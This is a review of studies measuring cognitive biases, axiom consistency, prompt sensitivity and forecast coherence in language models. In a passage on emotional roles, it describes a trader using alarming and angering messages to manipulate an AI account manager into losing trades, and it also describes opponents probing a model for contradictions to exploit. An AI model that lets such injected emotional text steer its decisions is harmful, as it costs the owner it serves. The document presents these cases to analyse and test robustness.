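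Each model first had to pass a basic competence test, such as always preferring some money to none. Of the nine models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo qualified for the gambles. Overall, the qualifying models were less loss-averse than people but more impatient. The result on losses fits Bini and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 always accepted a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, a bet that many people refuse. Impatience is harder to call a bias because, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, there is no agreed rational value for k.

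*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found the biased answer in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models showed less bias, so models do not become more human-like with size on every collection of tests.

### Problems that models have read about

Kahneman and Tversky's problems appear in many textbooks and web pages, often with the solutions. Researchers call it contamination when test material like this is in a model's training text. Contamination might explain Bini and colleagues' main result, because they used the original questions almost word for word. Textbooks give the correct answer when they cover the gambler's fallacy, but report what most people choose when they cover the $1,000 gamble. A model trained on both could have rational beliefs and human-like preferences without reasoning about either.

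One remedy is to change the names and numbers, as Hagendorff and colleagues did when they wrote their puzzles. A model then cannot recite a memorized answer, but it can still reuse a method. When the researchers showed GPT-3 two solved puzzles of one type, its accuracy on that type rose from 2% to 92%. It could answer those puzzles correctly by repeating a number from the question.

A stronger check is to change a problem's structure so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) altered well-known riddles to remove the trick. The nine models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still answered as if there were a trick 49.7% of the time. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A sunk-cost test could fail in the same way, because a model that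 has learned to abandon the project in such stories would pass the usual test but would also abandon a half-built factory that was worth finishing.

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) used textbook problems and versions with invented content. For both kinds, the prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The framing score is the share of safe choices when the question describes gains, minus the share when it describes the same outcomes as losses. The sunk-cost score is how much more often the model continues a project after reading about past spending. The anchoring score measures how far a number in the question pulls the model's estimate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

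| | Textbook, not named | Invented, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, named | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Sunk cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Anchoring | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.49 |

The framing effect appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. It was larger with invented content, so the model was not just repeating the textbook result. It may have been giving the answers that a framing experiment is expected to produce, although Bose used only one scenario per version. The zeros for sunk cost are less impressive because the prompts stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective.

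### New problems for recent models

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the classic test, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and many say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. All four of Bini and colleagues' large models got this right every time. But *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-5, a later model, committed the fallacy in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. Contamination may explain why the earlier models did better, but that study also asked for numerical probabilities, which may be harder than choosing between two statements.

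Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 30 management scenarios that cover six biases. Each scenario has two versions. The bias score is the average shift in a model's answers between the two versions, divided by the range of the answer scale. It is positive if the answers shift in the same direction as people's. For example, if a model's average answer moves in that direction from 6 to 8 on an 11-point scale, which has a range of 10, the score is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2.

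Only anchoring had a clearly positive bias score. Scores for framing, loss aversion, confirmation bias and escalation of commitment (a relative of the sunk-cost fallacy) were negative in every model, meaning that the models leaned the opposite way from the human bias. A negative score is not a pass. A manager who drops a good project because it has already cost a lot is still letting past spending affect the decision. The models may have detected a trap and overcorrected. More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias, and the reasoning models scored slightly worse than their counterparts, although this could be chance. The results for individual biases are tentative because each bias was tested with only five scenarios.

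Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, went further by inventing the facts as well, having ten models search small collections of documents about fictional people and events. In the sunk-cost test, each model's record already contained ten searches, which had either followed a dead end or covered neutral documents. Claude Opus 5 was 15 percentage points less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the neutral documents, and Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely. Whether the prompt attributed the earlier work to the model or to another assistant made no detectable difference. In people, feeling responsible for the original decision is part of what drives the bias, so the models may show the same bias for a different reason.

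The confirmation test added a user's tentative guess to the question. When the guess was wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, mainly because it retrieved less of the evidence against the guess. Opus 5 showed no detectable drop.

### When a bias is not a mistake

*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, which tested seven models on problems by Kahneman, Tversky and others, counts reasoning as rational if it follows the rules of logic and probability. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that this standard is too narrow. On his view, called ecological rationality, a rule of thumb is rational if it works well in the environment where people use it. For example, someone guessing which of two foreign cities is larger can do well by picking the one they have heard of, because large cities get mentioned more often.

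In Bose's anchoring test, gpt-oss-120B ignored the anchor when it knew the true figure, but adopted it almost exactly when the question was about an invented commodity. As Bose points out, the anchor was then the only information available, so using it may have been sensible. Jhang's anchoring test separates sensible use of an anchor from a mistake by attributing the same number to either a random-number generator or a reliable reference source. Following the number is a mistake if it came from the generator, but may not be if it came from the reference source.

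This defence can also be made for the models in Xiao and Yu's anchoring test. The first page of search results had one document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. Putting the wrong answer's document first raised the share of wrong answers by 26 points for Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt supplied all the evidence in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. But in their example, the full evidence favoured the right answer by three documents to two. The models searching for evidence could make only three tool calls, and a model that saw one document on each side had little reason to prefer either answer.

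That does not excuse everything Opus 5 did. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the document supporting the right one, but it was wrong in 43% of the 142 trials where it did not. Stopping at the first plausible source is reasonable when sources rarely conflict, but here checking another would have taken little effort.

Gigerenzer also argued that some apparent biases come from the way researchers present numbers. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. Many people think a positive result makes the disease likely. The same facts can be given as counts. Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill and 90 of them test positive, while 9,900 are healthy and 990 of them test positive. Only 90 of the 1,080 people who test positive, or about 8%, are ill. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that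 people reason better with counts like these. A base-rate score therefore depends partly on the format of the question, so Jhang's base-rate items use both percentages and counts.

Preference questions have a different problem, which is that some of the answers scored as biased can be defended as rational. All four large models tested by Bini and colleagues preferred an urn with known odds to one with unknown odds in every trial. Ellsberg's subjects had the same preference, and some decision theorists think it is rational. Bini and colleagues also class refusing a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 as human-like rather than rational, although a single refusal doesn't violate any axiom of rational choice.

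### One answer, two uses

A clear mistake can be the right output for some purposes. In one of Bini and colleagues' preference questions, a shopper is about to buy a jacket and a calculator, and the calculator is $5 cheaper at a branch five minutes away. People are more willing to make the trip when the calculator costs $15 than when it costs $125, even though they would save $5 either way. A model that recommended the trip only for the $15 calculator would be making this kind of mistake.

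| Use | Verdict on the model's answer |
|---|---|
| Predicting how customers will respond to a discount | Pass, because it matches what people do |
| Deciding whether the trip is worthwhile for a user | Fail, because the time and the saving are the same in both cases |

Prompts help only a little in switching a model from one use to the other. Telling models to think like a real-world retail investor lowered the share of rational answers to Bini and colleagues' preference questions by just 3.9 points, about as much as the rational-investor prompt raised it.

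Matching people on average is also easier than matching a particular person. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared people's answers with those of "digital twins", models set up to answer as specific individuals. Across all items, the correlation between person and twin ranged from 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the model. On the Linda, base-rate and sunk-cost problems, it was between −0.05 and 0.07, so the twins' answers predicted essentially nothing about which people would make the mistake. This might not matter to a company that only wants to know how many customers will respond to a discount, but it rules out using the twins to predict whether a particular customer will.

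An agent that buys things for someone has to combine the two tasks, since it needs to know what the user wants and then choose well. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* that such an agent never observes the user's true preferences and must infer them from prompts, past behaviour and other data. Those records include the user's biases. If a user has turned down every bet like the $110 coin toss, the agent could treat this as a dislike of losses to respect or as a mistake to correct. The user's past choices fit both readings, so the agent would have to ask.

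## Whether scores hold when wording, role and context change

Every score comes from a language model and a prompt together, so it can be treated as a fact about the model only if other reasonable prompts would give about the same result. Rewording a prompt can change the result, though. Chen and colleagues made GPT-3.5's purchases less consistent just by quoting prices the other way round.

A score can change for two reasons. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A change in the prompt can also shift the answers in one direction every time. Averaging over many runs reduces only the random variation.

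Random choice and a preference for the first option are easy to confuse. Suppose a model picks the riskier of two investments half the time in a test that lists each one first equally often. It may be choosing at random, or it may always pick the investment listed first. Only comparing its choices under the two orders can tell these cases apart.

### Measuring both kinds of variation

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested models with a single gamble. Each model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, an invented currency, and a certain amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and faced each choice 50 times. The researchers used the answers to estimate the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that it values as much as the gamble. A model that follows the average payoff has an estimated certainty equivalent of about 9.5, because it gambles when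 the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10.

The researchers measured random variation as the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent over repeated runs. They measured systematic shifts by changing details that should not matter and taking the gap between the highest and lowest certainty equivalents. They used 37 rewordings, such as "5 in 10 times" for 50%, and 31 added sentences, such as one stating that a financial adviser would review the answer. For these two groups, they left out the most extreme fifth of the results.

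| Spread, in tokens | Repeated runs | Option order | Answer format | Choices together or separate | Rewording | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 0.431 | 1.459 | 0.860 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0.185 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

A higher figure means a less stable model, although the paper's text describes Opus 5 as the most stable of the four. If option order made no difference, two measurements as noisy as Opus 5's would typically differ by about 0.35 tokens. The actual gap was 0.95 tokens, so order probably affected Opus 5's choices.

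Among OpenAI's models, later generations were mostly more stable and closer to risk neutrality. GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends arise because newer models calculate the average payoff, which is the same however the question is worded. Older models came closer to neutrality when the prompt told them to reason first, which supports this explanation.

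If this is right, the stability comes from a method for solving easy sums and may not extend to decisions that cannot be solved that way. The researchers also tried realistic scenarios. Answers changed little when the scenario attached a definite consequence to a bad outcome, such as a bridge closing, and changed more when it did not specify the goal. In some of those cases, most of the change came from adding a sentence stating what to maximise, which is relevant to the decision.

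In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) of the company Blossom AI simulated a hotel market with language models as buyers and sellers. The measured effect of two marketplace rules depended on the form sellers used to make offers. In the first version, sellers under the rules used a different form from other sellers, and the rules appeared to increase the total gain from trade by 87.4 units with the smallest model and 35.0 with the middle one. When every seller used the same form, the effects were +7.2 and −13.9.

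Zhu and Chang then took the four buyers who had apparently gained most with the largest model, by 229 units on average, and ran each case three more times. The average gain fell to 37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to 109.3. Some drop was bound to happen because the four cases were picked for their extreme results, but its size shows how little a single run can establish, even with the models' randomness set low.

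### Option order and labels

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, offered three pairs of gambles to 20 models and 360 people. They varied the order of the options, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain itself. Their order consistency score is

1 − the average gap between the shares of answers choosing a given option in the two orders

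If a model picks gamble A in 9 out of 10 runs when A comes first and in 4 out of 10 when A comes second, the gap is 0.5 and the score is 0.5. A model that chooses at random scores close to 1, since it picks A about half the time in either order. The score therefore needs to be read alongside what Ge and colleagues call decisiveness, the average share of answers that go to the more popular option. The random chooser's decisiveness would be close to 0.5.

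Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 were decisive and almost unaffected by order. Order strongly affected conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and gain-or-loss wording influenced them more than it influenced people. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. But this evidence comes from only three pairs of gambles, and presentation still had some effect on the reasoning models. When the researchers replaced stated odds with a list of past outcomes, every leading model they tested moved away from the choice with the highest average payoff, and the conversational models moved furthest.

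*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* separates a preference for an option from a preference for its position. Twelve models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. In one test, options A and B were the same portfolio, and scores ranged from 0 for a model that always chose the same letter to 1 for an unbiased model that chose each letter half the time. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, yet both had perfect scores for transitivity.

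The researchers corrected the transitivity scores for position bias by presenting each pair of portfolios in both orders and taking half the difference between the results, which cancels any fixed advantage of position. They argue, correctly, that the bias does no harm when the portfolios are identical. When the portfolios differ slightly, though, the correction can hide a real problem. Suppose being listed first adds 2 to the log-odds of a portfolio being chosen, and being the better portfolio adds 0.5. The log-odds of choosing the first option are then 2.5 when it is the better one and 1.5 when it is the worse one. Half the difference is 0.5, so the corrected result shows a preference for the better portfolio, but a customer who lists the worse one first will still get it about 82% of the time.

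Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that an option's position can determine a model's choice even when the answer is obvious. They offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that does not reason before answering, $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet. In those cases, the model still picked the ten-year option 47–53% of the time.

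The model's choices followed the position of the options, although the result looks like guessing. Changing the options' labels or raising the larger sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. Without a deadline, the same model's preference had held steady when the researchers swapped the order, so it passed an order check on one question but failed on a slightly harder one. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the option that could meet the deadline in 95–100% of their answers.

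### A test of the four axioms

Tak and colleagues wrote a separate test for each expected-utility axiom. A model's score is the share of cases in which its answers comply.

| Axiom | Questions | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The same choice twice, with the options in each order | The model cannot decide, or its answer depends on the order |
| Transitivity | All three pairs from a set of three options, some of them moral choices | The preferences form a cycle |
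| Continuity | $20 for certain, or a gamble between $30 and $10 whose odds rise in steps of 5 percentage points | The model switches more than once |
| Independence | Two options, then the same two after mixing each with a third | The preference reverses |

Models across families and sizes scored higher when they reasoned before answering. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail basic requirements of rationality and should not be used in economic settings. Such a conclusion depends closely on how the test presents the options. For example, a model that favours whichever option comes first fails the completeness test, even if it can compare the options easily.

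The researchers then examined Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on, more closely. The four tests did not detect its strong aversion to unknown odds because they state every probability. They also did not detect its tendency to quote lower prices for selling an object than for buying it. People usually do the reverse. If a model will sell a mug for $4 and buy it for $6, a trader can buy the mug, sell it back and make $2 each time. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to ask modest prices.

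### What a fear prompt changes

Tak and colleagues also tried to induce emotions in the model, either by prompting it to pretend to be a person who feels, for example, afraid, or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion to its internal activity as it worked. They had the model always choose its most likely next word, so random variation cannot explain the results.

A fear prompt made Qwen3-4B refuse essentially every gamble, regardless of the average payoff. Softer wording did not reliably weaken the effect. An anger prompt made it gamble more often, even when the gamble paid less on average. Changing the model's internal activity had smaller effects, and it still responded to the payoffs.

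Yet the model's score on the four axioms fell only modestly. The published scores for each strength of prompt are averages over four emotions, so they do not isolate the effect of fear, but there is good reason to expect a small drop, because an agent can refuse every gamble in the test and still satisfy all four axioms. The gambles had a 30–70% chance of winning and paid at most 15% more on average than the sure amount. An agent whose utility is the square root of its winnings satisfies the axioms and would refuse all of these gambles. The most attractive was equivalent to a 70% chance of about $164 against a certain $100. For this agent, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × √164, or about 9, and the certain $100 has a utility of 10.

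The fear prompt could therefore replace one set of coherent preferences with another. Both sets satisfy the axioms, so a model can score high even when whoever writes the prompt controls its choices. A client would want to know if their adviser had suddenly become extremely averse to risk.

The instructions may also have kept the score from falling. The prompts in the continuity and independence tests told the model to maximise its monetary gain, but the gambling task gave it no goal. Fear may impair a model's choices less when the prompt states a clear goal.

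The researchers put the emotional text in the system prompt, which the company running a product normally writes. A frightening sentence that a stranger puts on a web page might have less effect, and models larger than Qwen3-4B might resist it better. But Tak and colleagues found that reasoning, which raised the axiom scores, also made models more responsive to emotional prompts.

### Assigned roles

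Telling a model to act as a nurse or an economist is a milder way of changing its state. In their 2025 rerun of the budget tasks, Wang and colleagues assigned four models roles that differed in gender, age, education, ethnicity or occupation. None of their 112 comparisons of results with and without a role showed a significant change in the CCEI. Changing the randomness setting made no difference either.

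The models' preferences did change with their assigned roles. Wang and colleagues gave the same four models games about sharing money, contributing to a common fund and taking risks. Roles significantly changed the choices in 35.7% of 280 comparisons, and occupations did so more often (48.3%) than other characteristics (26.3%). A separate CCEI for each role cannot detect these changes, because it never compares purchases made in one role with those made in another.

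In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Modig and colleagues tried to shift models' choices by rewording the problem, assigning roles and altering the models' internal activity. In games about dividing money, most models favoured equal splits. Hiding the social setting moved them towards keeping more for themselves, and had a larger effect than assigning roles.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports a much worse result for roles. Wen gave budget tasks to OpenAI's o1-mini as a biotechnology expert, as an economist and as a "basic" agent with no speciality. The violation counts appear to be the number of runs, out of 100, that violated GARP.

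| Role | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, second version | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Andrews cites this as evidence that assigned roles substantially reduce GARP compliance. The CCEI scores are consistent with that claim, but the violation counts are not, because the first basic agent violated GARP more often than the biotechnology expert. The two basic agents also differ by 29 violations, so something other than the role affected the results. Wen's table gives the GPT model of Chen and colleagues a CCEI of 0.873, although Chen and colleagues reported averages of at least 0.997.

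A CCEI of 0.127 is so low that a misunderstood task or a scoring error seems at least as likely as a real change in the model's rationality. Wang and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they changed one feature at a time and compared each version with the same baseline. But they tested different models, so their result does not rule out an effect on o1-mini.

Roles may work partly by changing how much a model reasons. When Bini and colleagues told models to be rational investors, the share of preference answers given with high confidence rose by 6.6 percentage points, and the share based on deliberate reasoning rose by 11.4 points. Accounting for these changes significantly reduced the estimated effect of the role.

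### Consistency within one role

A defender of these tests can reply that nobody should expect the same preferences in every role. A good broker buys bonds for a nervous retiree and shares for a bold trader, and pooling the two accounts would make the broker look irrational. On this view, a tester should fix the role first and demand consistency only within it. Tak and colleagues discuss a similar idea about people, that an emotion may change what someone wants while their choices stay consistent with the new preferences. Their results only partly support this, because emotions lowered the axiom scores somewhat.

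A change in role can justify a change in choices when the role carries information about the person the model serves. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Kimi K3 valued a 20-token gamble at 9.60 when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a human. People tend to dislike risk, so a model that knows nothing else about the person can reasonably be more careful with their tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 9.50 in both cases, which is more consistent but not obviously better.

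The order in which a client lists two funds doesn't reflect what the client wants, so it shouldn't change the advice. Neither should writing "5 in 10" instead of 50%. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore want models to be unaffected by such details, but they leave open whether risk attitudes should stay the same when the situation itself changes.

Tone is harder to classify. A client who writes anxiously about losing money gives some evidence of what they want. But an adviser with thousands of users will hear from people with the same savings and plans who write differently, and from the same person in different moods. If tone alone determines the advice, testing each role separately won't reveal the problem.

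Consistency within an emotional role protects a model's owner only if nobody else can change the role. Suppose a model manages an account that holds a ticket with a 50% chance of $200. A trader sends an alarming message, and the model sells the ticket for $90. The trader then sends an infuriating message, and the model buys the ticket back for $110. The owner now has the same ticket and $20 less, even though each trade can be consistent within its own emotional role. Both trades fit the pattern that Tak and colleagues found with fear and anger.

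Even when the role is fixed, a test with small stakes does not reliably show how a model will behave with large ones. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised a gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million, the share of that payoff Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10% to about 24%. GPT-5.6 Sol's share rose from roughly zero to 8%, even though the model was almost perfectly stable in the token game. Becoming more cautious as stakes rise violates no axiom, and many people would want a model to do so. But a fund manager who tested a model with a small sum could be surprised by how it handled the whole fund.

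A tester who wants a score to apply to a particular service therefore has to decide which differences between its users should affect the advice. The prompt should state differences in goals, wealth and appetite for risk, and the model should respond to them. The tester can then vary everything else and check all the answers together for consistency. This is stricter than computing a separate CCEI for each role, and it would flag the trader's two messages.

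### Reporting the uncertainty

Benchmark papers seldom give readers enough information to judge whether scores hold when wording, role or context changes. Of the 445 benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review treats such estimates as good practice, since without them readers cannot tell whether one model is better than another or scored higher by chance.

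An error bar usually covers only one source of uncertainty. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, the usual 95% interval runs from about 77.5% to 82.5%. That range describes how much the score might change with another sample of similar questions in the same format and wording. A model that always picks the first option could give identical answers on every run, so repeating the test would suggest almost no uncertainty.

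Bean and colleagues recommend testing for known sensitivities, for example by including several phrasings of the same question. Human exams rarely need this, but small changes in wording are known to affect language models. The researchers also advise testing how much the required answer format affects performance, because 21.1% of the benchmarks demanded structured output that can itself be difficult to produce.

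A rationality benchmark should report the spread across runs separately from the spread across prompts. Opus 5's certainty equivalent varied by about 0.3 tokens between identical runs, but shifted by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether the choices were presented together or one at a time. An error bar based only on the variation between runs would make the model's attitude to risk look far more stable than it is.

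## Whether consistent choosers make better decisions

For a client who hands money to an AI system, a consistency score is useful only if consistent choosers tend to make good decisions. Researchers have studied this question of predictive validity for longer in people than in AI systems.

### Consistent people

In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues asked about 1,200 members of a Dutch household panel to divide budgets between two accounts in a risk task. Chen and colleagues later gave GPT-3.5 much the same task. People whose CCEI was one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, and the association held after the researchers controlled for income, education and other differences between households.

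That is a large difference for a short experiment to detect, but it doesn't show that consistency caused the wealth. Someone who has managed savings for years may just have had more practice at dividing money between accounts.

*Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) covers a wider range of skills and outcomes. Participants' tasks included resisting framing effects and sunk costs, giving consistent probabilities and applying a stated decision rule. They also reported how many bad outcomes they had experienced, from throwing away spoiled groceries to spending a night in jail. People with higher scores reported fewer, even after adjustments for cognitive ability and social background. But the total score combines consistency with several other skills, so the result cannot show how much consistency contributed.

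Both results describe groups. Nitsch and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reliability of Individual Economic Rationality Measurements*, found that a person's consistency score is only weakly reliable across repeated measurements. Unreliable scores usually make a real correlation look weaker. If the true correlation between consistency and wealth were 0.30, and the consistency score had a reliability of 0.5, researchers would expect to measure a correlation of only about 0.21 (0.30 × √0.5). The true link with wealth could therefore be stronger than the measured one, but a single score would still be a poor basis for judging an individual.

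Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) doubt that incoherence does much harm. For *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, they searched the research literature for evidence that it makes people poorer, less healthy or less happy, and found little. The job candidate with cyclical preferences loses $60 only if a corrupt dean offers the right three contracts, a situation few people ever face. The Dutch result counts against the strongest version of this view, although it may reflect a skill that helps with both budgets and savings rather than harm from inconsistency itself.

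Their argument is weaker for AI systems that trade with strangers. An opponent can ask a model thousands of questions overnight, each in a new chat, and keep only those that reveal a contradiction.

### Coherent forecasts and accurate ones

Forecasting is a convenient way to study this question in AI systems because researchers can eventually compare each forecast with what happened. The usual measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

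Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with different prompts. They took one set of questions from prediction markets and wrote another from news articles, all about events that happened after the models' training data ended. They then built groups of logically related questions from these sets and applied ten consistency checks. The table shows how closely inconsistency on some checks tracked the Brier score, and includes the models' error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

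| Measure | Correlation with forecast error, market questions | Correlation with forecast error, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation: an event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording: two descriptions of one event match | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication: if A guarantees B, A is no likelier than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Bounds on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
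| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check did best. Suppose a model gives a party a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of cutting taxes if it wins. To be consistent, the model must give a 30% chance to both happening. Answering 50% to everything fails this check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. A check that a model can't pass this way is more likely to reflect forecasting skill.

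On the news questions, the negation, rewording and implication checks predicted accuracy poorly. The failure rates that Filbry and colleagues found with similar checks are therefore weak evidence of how well current models forecast.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program prompted GPT-4o mini with a question and some related ones, adjusted the answers until they were coherent, and returned the adjusted answer to the original question. This improved consistency on the checks the program used, but it did not reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on other checks.

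### Betting against 15 models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested newer models and looked for every contradiction in a set of forecasts at once. They chose 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each, making 100 stock-days. For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's last 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, and asked it to forecast the next one. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. They then asked for the probability of every combination of ranges, such as "below −1 or above 1", except "none" and "all". This gave 2⁴ − 2 = 14 questions, each asked in a separate chat.

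The researchers used the Dutch book program that Andrews proposed to calculate the largest guaranteed profit from each set of 14 answers. In one particularly incoherent set, the model gave a 40% probability to a return from −1 to 0, 38.33% to one from 0 to 1, and 81.67% to one from −1 to 1, which allowed a guaranteed profit of about 0.011.

The average profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores were much closer together, between 0.197 and 0.216, but the models ranked in nearly the same order on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

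Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt, using only GPT-OSS-120B.

| Change | Effect on guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| All 14 questions in one prompt | Fell almost to zero |
| Each question paired with its opposite | Fell |
| Past frequency of each range added | Fell |
| Company's name added | Rose |
| Company's name and a news headline added | Rose sharply |
| Step-by-step forecasting method added | Rose sharply |
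| Irrelevant note added | Rose for most notes, as much as tenfold |

The irrelevant notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone was at 70% battery. One of the largest increases came from a note in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed a probability of about 70%. A sensible forecaster might give that guess a little weight, but the same note accompanied all 14 questions, and 70% cannot be a good guess for both an event and its opposite.

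These contradictions were mostly systematic. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging over the runs helped only a little. The model was less coherent on questions that linked two stocks or several days. This is a concern for portfolio planning, because a portfolio's risk depends on how likely its stocks are to fall together.

Asking related questions together helps, as Filbry and colleagues also found, but a user who asks only one question does not get this benefit. Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that the 15 models would rank in the same order under other prompts. A headline might even make a forecast less coherent but more accurate.

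### Why coherence and accuracy go together

The most obvious explanation for the correlation is general ability, since a more capable model could both forecast better and answer more consistently. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. The ten checks combined tracked forecast error only slightly better than MMLU scores did. A second measure of inconsistency, which compares each gap with the noise in a simulated forecaster, tracked it clearly better, with correlations of 0.85 on market questions and 0.66 on news questions. Consistency may therefore provide information that an exam score doesn't, though one exam is a crude measure of ability.

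General ability explains the stock forecast results less well. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, ahead of much newer and more capable ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The study used each provider's default reasoning setting, so the ranking may partly reflect how much each model reasoned before answering.

Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is simple arithmetic. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends an older theorem to show that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set lowers their total squared error whatever happens. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance of a blockade or quarantine of Taiwan and an 88% chance of neither, which add up to 123%. The nearest coherent answers are 23.5% and 76.5%.

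| | Total squared error if it happens | Total squared error if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 35% and 88% | 1.197 | 0.137 |
| 23.5% and 76.5% | 1.170 | 0.110 |

The total falls by about 0.026 either way, so an incoherent forecaster could always have avoided some error without knowing more about the world. For Mistral Small 3.2, a guaranteed profit of 0.199 implies that at least 0.003 of its Brier score was avoidable. The Brier scores of all 15 models spanned only 0.019, so this effect alone could explain a noticeable part of the ranking.

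The theorem does not guarantee a better answer to any particular question. If the blockade happens, the error on the first question rises from 0.42 to 0.59, because the adjustment lowered an already low probability, and all of the gain comes from the second question. This helps explain why Paleka and colleagues saw no reliable improvement when their program adjusted a group of answers and returned one of them.

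Daily stock returns are also close to unpredictable. If returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster that used that curve and ignored the price history would expect a Brier score of about 0.205, in the middle of the models' range. The 0.91 correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between models that handle routine probabilities well and models that handle them badly. It is weaker evidence about forecasts that require judgement, such as whether a company will go bankrupt. Some models' training data may also have covered the dates in the study. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both accurate and coherent, which would strengthen the correlation, but the narrow range of scores suggests this had little effect.

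Even with a perfect correlation across models, a user would not know which answer to trust. At least one of Gemini's two figures on Taiwan is wrong, but the figures alone don't show which. Coherent answers can also all be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. The forecaster's probabilities are all 0 or 1 and never contradict one another, so nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

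A milder version of this happens in practice. Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence in most answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. But the model was close to certain on most questions, including ones about fictional people and objects, where a reasonable answer would often be near 50%.

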